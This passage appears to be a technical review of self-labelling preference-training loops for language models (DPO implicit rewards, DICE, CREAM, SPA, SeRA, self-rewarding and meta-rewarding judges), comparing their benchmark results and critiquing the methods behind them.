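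The explicit reward model also gave better results in training. Lin and colleagues tested their two iterative DPO runs on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model as judge, and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Their algorithm fixes the reward function before the loop starts, even when it is the implicit reward, so the smaller gain comes from less accurate ranking, not circularity. However, the comparison covers only one small model.

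The gap is larger on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests whether a judge can pick the answer whose style fits the request, such as a terse legal definition or a chatty explanation for teenagers. Zhou and Li compared an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 family. The explicit model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO policy's implicit reward ordered 55.4% correctly. On picking the right answer out of four, where guessing gives 25%, they scored about 39% and 31% respectively.

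### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

The gap is puzzling because an explicit reward model and an implicit one can share the same network, data and loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to how each one computes its score. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies the whole answer's representation $h$ by one learned vector. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer.

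Suppose that training changes only this last stage of each model. One step on a pair then changes the explicit reward of some new answer $\bar y$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h(\bar y),\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is larger when the model orders the pair wrongly. The new answer gains if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's, whatever words it uses.

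For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new answer and one in a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. If the contexts are identical, the coefficient for token $a$ in the new answer and token $b$ in the winner is

$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)-\pi(b)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$$

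where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives "sure" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.4, and spreads the rest thinly over other words. If the winner contains "sure", the coefficient is +0.41 for "sure", −0.49 for "certainly" and −0.09 for a word that makes no sense there. The synonym is pushed down hardest because it was the main competitor for the same probability. The loser's tokens enter with the opposite sign, so synonyms of rejected words can gain.

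Razin and colleagues prove that, for answers one token long, training never changes the gap between the implicit rewards of two tokens that were absent from the training answers, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank these tokens if the representations separate good answers from bad.

They then trained all of the models' parameters to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over answers that disagreed. The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit rewards scored about 2%. Chance is about 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards rank nearly every paraphrased pair in the wrong order.

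Tests on ordinary preference data gave less extreme results. These are average accuracies over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| | Same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| | Same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
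| | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The chat results are weaker evidence for the wording explanation than they first appear. Paraphrasing lowered the two judges' accuracy by almost the same amount, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and translation narrowed the gap between them. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out answers already express familiar kinds of content in new words, which would explain why the implicit reward is less accurate even before paraphrasing. The mathematics run is more convincing because the judges were equally accurate on held-out problems, but on a second set of mathematics pairs the implicit reward fell to chance while the explicit model stayed near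 99%.

A change of subject had the opposite effect. After training on chat, the implicit reward was far better on one mathematics set and clearly better on code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) also found that, on mathematics, implicit rewards outperformed six publicly available reward models, including some that score each step of a solution.

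### Judging an answer is easier than producing it

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This contradicts an earlier explanation for the gap, which was that an implicit reward must learn both because it can raise an answer's score only by raising its probability. To score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, that factor is 148. If correct answers began with a total probability of one in a billion, they would still turn up less than once in six million samples.

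They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. On unseen networks of ten points, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the same policy produced no valid routes when sampled once on each network. Having to generate answers therefore can't be what generally limits the implicit reward's accuracy.

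A policy may be able to recognise a correct answer that it can't write, but this ability is of limited use for self-labelling because the loop only ranks answers that the policy has sampled.

### The test on the policy's own answers

Chen and colleagues tested the implicit reward on the policy's own answers. They took 500 pairs from the first self-labelled round of DICE on the Zephyr model and asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was better. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same 60,000 pairs agreed on 62.4%, and an outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%.

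With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The lead over the outside model could be due to chance, but the 7-point lead over the model with the same training data probably isn't.

That result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, even though one of their three starting models was the same Mistral model that Chen and colleagues used. When Lin and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate on held-out pairs (81.7% and 81.6%), and the explicit model was more accurate on other datasets (69.2% against 66.4%). The training recipes differed somewhat, but the most obvious difference between the two studies is the test pairs.

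The implicit reward may be better at ranking text from its own policy than other text. Its score depends on the exact tokens in a text. The policy's samples consist mostly of tokens to which the policy assigns high probability, and its probabilities may be more reliable for those tokens. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The way DICE selects pairs offers another explanation. Each pair contains the answers with the highest and lowest length-adjusted implicit rewards out of 16, so the test used pairs whose implicit rewards, apart from the length adjustment, were far apart. Its rivals were tested on the same pairs, whether or not they rated the two answers very differently. A fairer comparison would use random pairs of the policy's answers, or each method's own highest- and lowest-rated answers. The 69.8% is still a useful measure of the quality of the labels that DICE trains on,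 and suggests that GPT-4o would reverse about three labels in ten, or some 2,900 in a batch of 9,600.

Agreement with GPT-4o is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, as Lin and colleagues note, although Chen and colleagues describe the dataset as human preference data. A judge trained on it may therefore agree more with GPT-4o because it reproduces the preferences of related models, including any that people don't share. This should affect the two judges trained on UltraFeedback about equally, but it could put the outside model at a disadvantage if its labels came from other sources.

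*AgenticGen* (2026) trains a model to plan and draft video advertisements. The preferred response in each pair is the one with the better business results, so no AI judge is involved. After DPO, the implicit reward ordered 56.5% of the strategy pairs and 58.3% of the draft pairs correctly. Before DPO, ranking by the model's plain likelihood was no better than guessing. Advertising results are noisy, so even a very good judge might score well below 100%.

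Despite its flaws, the DICE test is probably a better guide to self-labelling than a general benchmark is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examined how well reward models' accuracy predicted the improvement from training with them. Accuracy on prompts from the training set was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark.

### After the first round

The 69.8% describes one judge and one batch of answers, and both change in the next round.

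Accuracy can fall even if the judge stays the same, because a better policy produces fewer obviously bad answers. Suppose the judge's errors and the quality gaps between answers both follow bell curves of equal width. The judge then orders 75% of pairs correctly. If training halves the spread in quality and the errors stay the same size, accuracy drops to 65%, and halving the spread again brings it to 58%. A frozen explicit reward model would lose accuracy in the same way.

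In DICE, the judge also changes. By the second self-labelled round, it has learned partly from first-round labels, about 30% of which GPT-4o would reverse. If the mistakes are random, this need not make the judge worse, and it could even be more accurate than the labels it learned from. But mistakes with a common cause, such as a preference for certain wordings, carry over to the new judge, and an agreement rate can't distinguish them from random ones.

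Correct labels would not remove the risk entirely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. The preferences follow these rewards, but DPO can still favour the answer with reward 1, depending on how often each pair appears in the data. In a self-labelling loop, those frequencies depend partly on which answers the policy samples.

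Some methods deal with drift by retraining the judge. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) argues that the reward model needs frequent updates because the policy keeps changing. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, PRIME, which keeps a separate implicit reward model and updates it on whether the policy's latest answers were correct. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested PRIME and two related methods on fresh answers during training. The rank correlation between implicit reward and actual outcome settled between 0.5 and 0.75, which means 75% to 88% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. These judges stayed accurate with a continuing supply of outcome scores, which a purely self-labelling loop lacks.

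A signal computed from the policy itself can also stay reliable during training. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) weights solutions by how useful they are to the policy as worked examples, and finds that this measure's correlation with reasoning quality is stable throughout training. However, an answer check gives wrong solutions no reward, so the policy's signal only has to rank the correct ones. For DICE, the win rate rose for two self-labelled rounds and fell in the third. Chen and colleagues report label agreement only for the first round, so it is unknown whether the labels had become worse by the third.

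## What happens when the implicit reward runs the loop?

Two groups have run this loop for several rounds and reported the result of each round. In Chen and colleagues' version, DICE, the policy's win rate rose by more than half in two rounds. In a plainer version that Wang and colleagues ran as a baseline for CREAM, Llama 2's accuracy fell by nine points in two rounds. The most important difference between the two versions is probably what each policy had learned before it started labelling.

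### DICE: two good rounds and a bad one

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. Both had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. DICE follows the round of iterative DPO described earlier, with 16 answers per prompt, the previous policy as the reference for scoring and a penalty of $\alpha$ per character. Replayed UltraFeedback pairs make up 50% of each round's training data for Zephyr and 10% for Llama 3.

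The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts and used GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both sides wrote equally long answers. The other test, Arena-Hard, has 500 technical problems, and Mistral Large judged the answers.

| | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
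|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69 | 10.17 | 18.20 | 22.32 |
| Prompted self-judge, round 1 | 15.36 | 13.96 | 20.30 | 26.46 |
| Round 2 | 14.14 | 13.47 | 21.80 | 27.99 |
| Round 3 | 13.95 | – | 16.86 | – |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03 | 18.15 | 25.08 | 33.52 |
| Round 2 | 20.71 | 18.45 | 27.55 | 39.13 |
| Round 3 | 14.02 | – | 20.61 | – |

DICE beat the prompted self-judge, in which the same policy graded its answers from 0 to 5, in every round and on both tests. The AlpacaEval figures somewhat overstate DICE's performance, because Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval scores to choose $\beta$ and the replay share, and the judge belongs to the same family as the GPT-4 model that labelled UltraFeedback. The gains are just as clear on Arena-Hard, which has neither problem because they kept the same settings without further tuning and used a judge from another company.

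Most of the gain came in round 1, before the judge had trained on any of its own labels. The judge in that round was the finished DPO model and its reference, so a frozen copy of the two would have produced the same labels. Round 1 added 6.3 of the 8.0 points Zephyr gained and 6.9 of Llama 3's 9.4. Round 2, the first in which the judge had trained on its own labels, added the other 1.7 and 2.5. In round 3 the models lost 6.7 and 6.9 points, which left both only slightly better than when they started.

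That pattern doesn't prove that circular labelling caused the fall, because no arm kept the first judge frozen for three rounds. The closest comparison was a reinforcement learning run that used Zephyr's original implicit reward throughout. It reached only 13.32, but Chen and colleagues did little to tune it. They suspect that the third round failed because every round used the same prompts.

They also think that fresh answers were one of the main sources of the gain, regardless of what labelled them. A policy that trains on a fixed set of pairs can reduce its loss by making the rejected answers in that set less likely. If it has meanwhile become more likely to give a bad answer that isn't in the set, no training pair directly discourages that answer. Sampling from the current policy brings such answers into the data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference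 Distillation* (2026) supports this view, finding that iterative DPO consistently beats the offline version when an explicit preference model supplies the labels. At least some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on self-labelling.

### How much the length penalty and replay contributed

Chen and colleagues repeated Zephyr's first round with different settings. The starting model scored 12.69 with length control and 10.71 without.

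| Replay share | Length penalty $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| 0% | 0.023 | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| 0% | 0.046 | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |
| 50% | 0 | 15.92 | 19.08 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 0.023 | 19.03 | 17.67 | 1,848 |
| 50% | 0.046 | 14.91 | 10.80 | 1,185 |

With neither correction, training on the implicit reward barely improved the length-controlled win rate, and the policy mostly learned to write longer answers. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.023 cut the average length gap between winners and losers from 1,031 characters to −21 and raised the length-controlled win rate by more than five points. The raw win rate also rose, even though the answers were shorter, so the test's length correction doesn't explain the improvement.

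A length penalty doesn't distinguish between two equally long answers. The implicit reward must therefore have already contained useful information about quality, which its bias toward longer answers had hidden. But the penalty has to be about the right size. Doubling it made answers less than half as long and pushed the raw win rate below the starting model's.

Where the correction is applied also matters. When Chen and colleagues penalized length in the training loss instead of correcting the biased labels, the best length-controlled score was 16.30.

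Matching lengths removes length bias but leaves any bias that nobody has measured. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward for a single bias redirects optimisation pressure towards others, and extends the argument to DPO's implicit reward. A policy that can no longer gain by writing more might, for example, gain by sounding more confident or adding more headings. Chen and colleagues report no measurements that would show whether this happened in DICE.

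Replay contributed much less than the length penalty. In Zephyr's first round it raised the length-controlled score from 18.88 to 19.03, which is well within the noise for 805 prompts. It may have helped in the second round. Without replay, the second round did not improve on the first round's 18.88, whereas with 50% replay the best score over two rounds was 20.71. Even that difference of 1.8 points could be partly chance.

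Llama 3 scored 26.93 without replay, 27.55 with a 10% share of replayed data and 23.59 with a 50% share. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's own answers are good enough to make old pairs less useful. Replay also failed to prevent the collapse in round 3, when Zephyr's win rate fell to 14.02 even though half its data was still UltraFeedback.

Chen and colleagues report no further improvement after three rounds, counting the original DPO training as the first, and warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse. The CREAM experiments come close to testing that warning.

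### CREAM: the loop without preference data

Wang and colleagues began with instruction-tuned Llama models, which they call M0. They fine-tuned each one on about 3,400 human-annotated example answers from the Open Assistant dataset to get M1, then ran two rounds of training on self-labelled data to get M2 and M3. For each prompt, the policy wrote five answers, and the researchers used its implicit reward, measured relative to M0, to pick the best and worst.

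The prompts came from Open Assistant and from the training sets of five tests: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science facts), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K (mathematics). The final score is average accuracy on those five tests, so it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

| Source and treatment of labels | Llama 3, M2 | Llama 3, M3 | Llama 2, M2 | Llama 2, M3 |
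|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-labels | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Self-labels with a penalty on large margins | 81.03 | 81.81 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| Self-labels with hand-set smoothing | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| External judge | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

M1 scored 80.24 on Llama 3 and 49.35 on Llama 2. Plain self-labels did little for Llama 3 and seriously harmed Llama 2. In a separate run with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the plain loop lowered the average from 55.41 to 49.33, so using a somewhat larger model didn't solve the problem.

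These runs also suggest that reusing prompts is not the main cause of decline. Wang and colleagues used different prompts in each round, and Llama 2 still lost almost eight points in its second round.

The external judge shows how much Llama 2 could learn from good labels on the same prompts. The judge was the InternLM2 reward model, which Wang and colleagues also gave the correct answers from the tests' training sets. Much of its 19-point lead over plain self-labels may therefore come from access to those answers rather than from the kind of reward model.

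On Llama 3, CREAM averaged 83.37 across five tests, against 82.12 for the model trained on an external judge's labels. Nearly all of that lead comes from GSM8K, where the externally judged model fell from 80.82 to 76.04 in the last round while CREAM reached 81.73. The other four scores were close, with CREAM ahead on two, level on one and behind on one. CREAM also smoothed its labels, but the externally judged run did not, so the result doesn't show that self-labels were more accurate.

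With more rounds, the plain loop got much worse even on Llama 3. Its average fell to 79.32 at M4, 75.55 at M5 and 68.59 at M6, although plain self-labelling had looked harmless for this model up to M3. CREAM peaked at 83.65 at M4, then slipped to 83.08 at M5 and 82.73 at M6.

Wang and colleagues also tried the prompted self-judge on Llama 3. The average was 77.62 at M2 and 77.17 at M3, below both M1 and the plain implicit reward. Adding CREAM's smoothing to the prompted judge raised the M3 average to 80.59.

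### How CREAM decides how far to trust its labels

CREAM compares the current policy's ranking of the five answers with the previous policy's. Five answers make ten pairs. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by ten. The consistency rate rescales the average of $\tau$ over all prompts to run from 0 to 1:

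$$C=\frac{\bar\tau+1}{2}$$

If the two policies agree on seven pairs out of ten, $\tau$ is 0.4 and $C$ is 0.7. The rate then sets the strength of the label smoothing described earlier:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

When successive policies disagree a lot, $C$ is near one half and the policy learns little from its labels.

In the plain loop on Llama 3, successive policies ordered pairs of answers differently more often than they ordered them the same way. The average $\tau$ was −0.22 between M1 and M2 and −0.08 between M2 and M3. M1 and M2 ranked the same answers best and worst for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from random rankings. With CREAM, $\tau$ was 0.46 between M1 and M2 and 0.84 between M2 and M3, and the policies ranked the same answers best and worst for 19% and 59% of prompts, respectively.

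The exact figures may be unreliable. For the plain loop, the paper also reports an average Spearman correlation, another measure of rank agreement, of +0.36 between M1 and M2. For rankings of five answers, that is mathematically incompatible with a Kendall average of −0.22.

If the rankings really did change this much, the plain loop's standard moved from round to round, and each policy trained on preferences that didn't match the next policy's. The ideal calculation would instead predict that the loop simply entrenches one fixed set of preferences.

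Agreement between rounds doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Wang and colleagues measured how often each method ranked self-generated pairs correctly, and even CREAM reached at most about 70%. Smoothing also weakens each update, so the next policy stays closer to the last one and naturally agrees with it more; a policy that didn't change at all would have a consistency rate of 1.

In the first round, M0 has no implicit reward of its own, so CREAM ranks responses by M0's plain log-probability. Wang and colleagues report an average consistency rate of 0.39 for this round in the appendix and call it acceptable. But a rate below one half gives the reversed label more weight than the original, so the loss is lowest when the policy gives its own labelled winner a 39% chance of being better.

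If CREAM used that rate, its first gain came from training slightly against its own labels and towards the answers that were more likely under M0, which is a weak form of sharpening. It's unclear whether it did, because the main results list a rate of 0.73 for what seems to be the same round.

CREAM attributes its success to consistency identifying unreliable labels. If so, giving each prompt its own consistency rate should work better than using one average for the whole dataset, but it scored 82.24 at M3, against 83.37 for the average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, since each prompt's rate is based on only five answers. That is plausible, but it is still unclear whether CREAM helps by finding bad labels or just by training less hard on all of them.

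They tried to rule out the simpler explanation by multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25, which gave 81.32 at M3. That test is weaker than it looks because AdamW, their optimiser, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying the loss by a constant barely changes how far the parameters move. Lowering the learning rate or training for fewer steps would have been a better test.

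In another comparison, the external judge helped much more by choosing the labels than by improving the smoothing. Wang and colleagues first let the policy supply the labels while the judge provided the second ranking for the consistency rate, which sets how far to trust those labels. Llama 2's average at M2 was then about 50.2, about a point above M1's 49.35. When the judge supplied the labels themselves, the average was 58.86, more than nine points above M1.

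### Why the two experiments came out differently

An answer's implicit reward depends on how the model was trained. In DICE, the model was trained with DPO on 60,000 comparisons, so a high reward means that an answer resembles the winning answers in those comparisons more than the losing ones.

For CREAM's first round, the earlier training was fine-tuning on 3,400 example answers from Open Assistant, so a high reward means that this fine-tuning made an answer more likely. Nothing in that training contrasted a good answer with a bad one. If two solutions to a GSM8K problem are in the same style and only one is correct, imitating chat answers does little to raise the probability of the correct one more than the other. Any preference training that Llama received before its release doesn't help either, because both M1 and M0 include it and its effect largely cancels in the ratio.

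The quality of the first reward can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 went through the same fine-tuning and only Llama 2 fell sharply by M3. Bad labels may do less harm to a stronger model. If most of its sampled answers are correct, many pairs contain two correct answers, and a wrong label on such a pair has little effect on accuracy. The loops also differ in length control, replay, number of samples and choice of reference model. They were tested on different tasks too, and a model can write more appealing chat answers without getting more science questions right.

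### Varying the amount of preference data

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, because it varies the number of labelled pairs used to train the first implicit reward. The method, SPA, first trains a fine-tuned Mistral model with DPO on a small set of UltraFeedback pairs. In each later round, the policy writes two answers to each of thousands of new prompts. SPA labels each pair using the implicit reward, which compares the current policy with the original fine-tuned model, and then continues training from the current policy.

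These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two self-labelled rounds:

| Labelled pairs at the start | After DPO on those pairs | After two rounds of SPA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.85 | 10.36 | 2.5 |
| About 1,000 | 7.68 | 12.36 | 4.7 |
| About 2,000 | 9.03 | 16.23 | 7.2 |
| About 6,000 | 11.37 | 18.52 | 7.2 |

The self-labelled rounds improved the model more when the loop started with more preference data, up to about 2,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues also ran the loop with no preference pairs of their own, using the ratio between Mistral's instruction-tuned model and its base model as the first reward, a setup similar to CREAM's. The win rate then rose only from 10.14 to 11.59. These results fit the idea that the loop spreads existing preference information to new prompts, and so helps little when it starts with none.

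The results vary from run to run, however. With three different random samples of 2,000 pairs, the two-round score was 16.23, 13.77 and 16.38.

SPA has no length penalty, and its raw scores suggest that it needed one. After three rounds starting from 2,000 pairs, the raw win rate rose from 7.68 to 21.13, while the length-controlled rate rose from 9.03 to 15.39. The gap was larger on Llama 3, where the raw rate rose by 9.5 points and the length-controlled rate by 0.9. Longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. On Mistral, the length-controlled score was also slightly lower after three rounds than after two.

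Kim and colleagues reran the second round with different ways of labelling, starting each time from the same model, which scored 10.57:

| How the labels were made | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward against the original fine-tuned model | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward against the previous policy | 13.73 | 17.66 |
| PairRM, an external reward model | 13.57 | 13.72 |
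| Log-probability alone | 12.83 | 12.35 |

SPA concludes that the implicit reward beats a fixed external model because it keeps up with the policy's changing answers. The length-controlled figures support this only modestly. PairRM came within 0.2 points of one version of the implicit reward and within 1.5 of the other. Both gaps are smaller than the spread between SPA's three random samples. Even plain log-probability, which uses no preference information directly, raised the score by more than two points. Some of the improvement in every row must therefore come from sharpening or from training on fresh answers.

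SPA also smooths the labels on the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence. To estimate confidence, it imitates a more strongly tuned policy by mixing next-token scores, as Liu and colleagues did. Together these steps added about one point to the length-controlled score after three rounds, so most of SPA's gain doesn't depend on them.

### Using the implicit reward to choose among old labels

The implicit reward can also select pairs that somebody else has labelled. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) uses it both to select existing pairs and to label new ones. From the second round on, SeRA keeps the 70% of the original UltraFeedback pairs in which the labelled winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by the most. It replaces the other 30% with new pairs made from the policy's own answers. In the pairs it keeps, the external labels still determine which answer is treated as better.

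This filter is good at removing wrong labels. Ko and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and used them to train the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. As judged by Claude 3, ordinary DPO then beat the untuned model on 53.6% of test prompts, and SeRA beat it on 68.3%. The policy learns mostly from correctly labeled pairs, so a swapped pair tends to have a small or negative margin and the filter drops it. This implies that the filter can't catch a bias that most of the labels share.

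Training on the filtered pairs did somewhat weaken the link between TinyLlama's implicit reward and answer length. After ordinary DPO on the full dataset, length explained 13% of the variation in the reward, and GPT-4's quality scores explained 8%. After training on the filtered pairs, each explained 8%. These percentages come from comparing rewards across different prompts, which the implicit reward isn't designed for, so they probably understate how well it ranks answers to the same prompt.

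*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selects pairs by their implicit reward gap, which it uses to measure difficulty. The paper describes the implicit reward's continued alignment with the policy during training as an advantage. That is a reasonable argument for using the implicit reward to choose useful examples whose labels are already trusted. But when the implicit reward supplies the labels, this alignment makes the loop circular.

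From the third round on, SeRA also guards against a drifting judge by averaging the rewards from the last two policy updates, with 70% of the weight on the more recent one. This reduces the influence of a quirk from any single update on the labels. Giving the older update a small weight improved results slightly, but a large weight made them worse.

Unlike DICE, SeRA didn't decline in the rounds tested. TinyLlama's win rate against the untuned model was 70.2% after two rounds, 73.1% after three, 74.5% after four and 74.8% after five, counting an initial round of ordinary DPO. Externally labelled pairs made up most of SeRA's data in every round, but that may not fully explain the result, because Zephyr's win rate in DICE fell sharply in the third self-labelled round even though half its data was externally labelled. SeRA also filtered its old pairs, averaged its rewards and used a much smaller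 model in this test, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

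## What happens when the model is prompted to grade itself?

A prompted self-judge reads a finished answer and writes a grade for it, usually after a short explanation. Its score therefore depends on $\pi_\theta(\text{grade}\mid\text{instructions},x,y)$, whereas the implicit reward depends on the probability of the answer itself. The two scores can conflict within one model. A model that rarely writes a correct proof may still detect an error in a wrong one, because it can read the whole argument and write out a check before grading it. The prompted judge also needs no reference model.

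The model's written grades are less directly tied to training. No formula gives the effect of a DPO round on them, and they shift only because the same parameters produce both answers and grades. The judge may improve as the model gets better at following instructions, but it may also drift, or stop telling answers apart once most of them are good. The theorems in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* don't cover written grades.

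### The first self-rewarding model

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues started by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 70B on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a dataset of answers that people had written and ranked. The first set, 3,200 top-ranked human answers, taught the model to respond to requests. The second, 1,630 examples, taught it to judge answers. To make the second set, the researchers had a model fine-tuned only on the first set explain and score other Open Assistant answers, then kept the outputs whose scores matched the human ranking.

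The grading prompt awards an answer up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and showing expert quality. The prompt's wording greatly affects how well the model's grades match human rankings. Before any judge training, they agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another that described the five grades as multiple-choice options.

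Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but the first is fine-tuning on the seed data, so the model trained on its own labels only twice.

| | Seed data only | Self-labelled round 1 | Self-labelled round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
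| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (trivia) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The win rate isn't corrected for length, and the answers more than doubled in length, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from better quality. Human annotators also preferred the later models in a blind comparison, but they were the researchers themselves and the comparison covered 50 prompts. Performance on mathematics and trivia got slightly worse.

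Most of the judge's improvement came from training on the human-filtered judging examples, which raised its agreement by 13.6 points. The two self-labelled rounds together added 3 points. The test set had 541 answers to about 190 prompts, so chance could explain part of that smaller gain.

There were also two less obvious outside influences. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and Meta had tuned that model on over a million human annotations. Claude 2 was used as an external judge to decide when each round should stop, by comparing answers from successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts. Hard self-labels don't provide a stopping point of their own.

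### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from a weakness in this design. The loop trains the model to answer and leaves its judging to chance. A judge that doesn't improve has more and more trouble separating the improving answers, so further training gains little or exploits the judge's mistakes. The proposed remedy is to let the same model judge its own judgments:

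1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one eleven times. The average is the answer's score.
2. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a DPO pair, as before.
3. For judge training, the method picks the answer whose eleven grades varied most.
4. The model, now acting as "meta-judge", sees two of those judgments at a time, in both orders, and says which one applies the grading rules better.
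5. The wins and losses give each judgment an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, and the top and bottom judgments form a second DPO pair.

Step 2 applies a length rule. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and the rule's parameter is 0.1, every answer that scores at least 4.8 counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the winner. The loser is the longest answer that scores at most 3.2.

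The researchers first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. For comparison, they ran plain self-rewarding with the same kind of length rule. They tested each judge by having it pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model and comparing its choices with GPT-4's.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
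|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, plain self-rewarding | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Length-controlled win rate, meta-rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, plain | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, meta-rewarding | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters in both loops, so this is better evidence than the original experiment gave that prompting a model to judge itself can improve its chat answers over several rounds. The final Arena-Hard scores were 29.1 and 27.3, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

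The table supports the explanation less well. The two judges differed most after round 2, when they labelled the data for round 3, yet plain self-rewarding gained more in that round (4.5 points against 2.8). By round 4 the untrained judge had caught up. On a separate set of 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, every judge from either loop agreed with GPT-4 only 52% to 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

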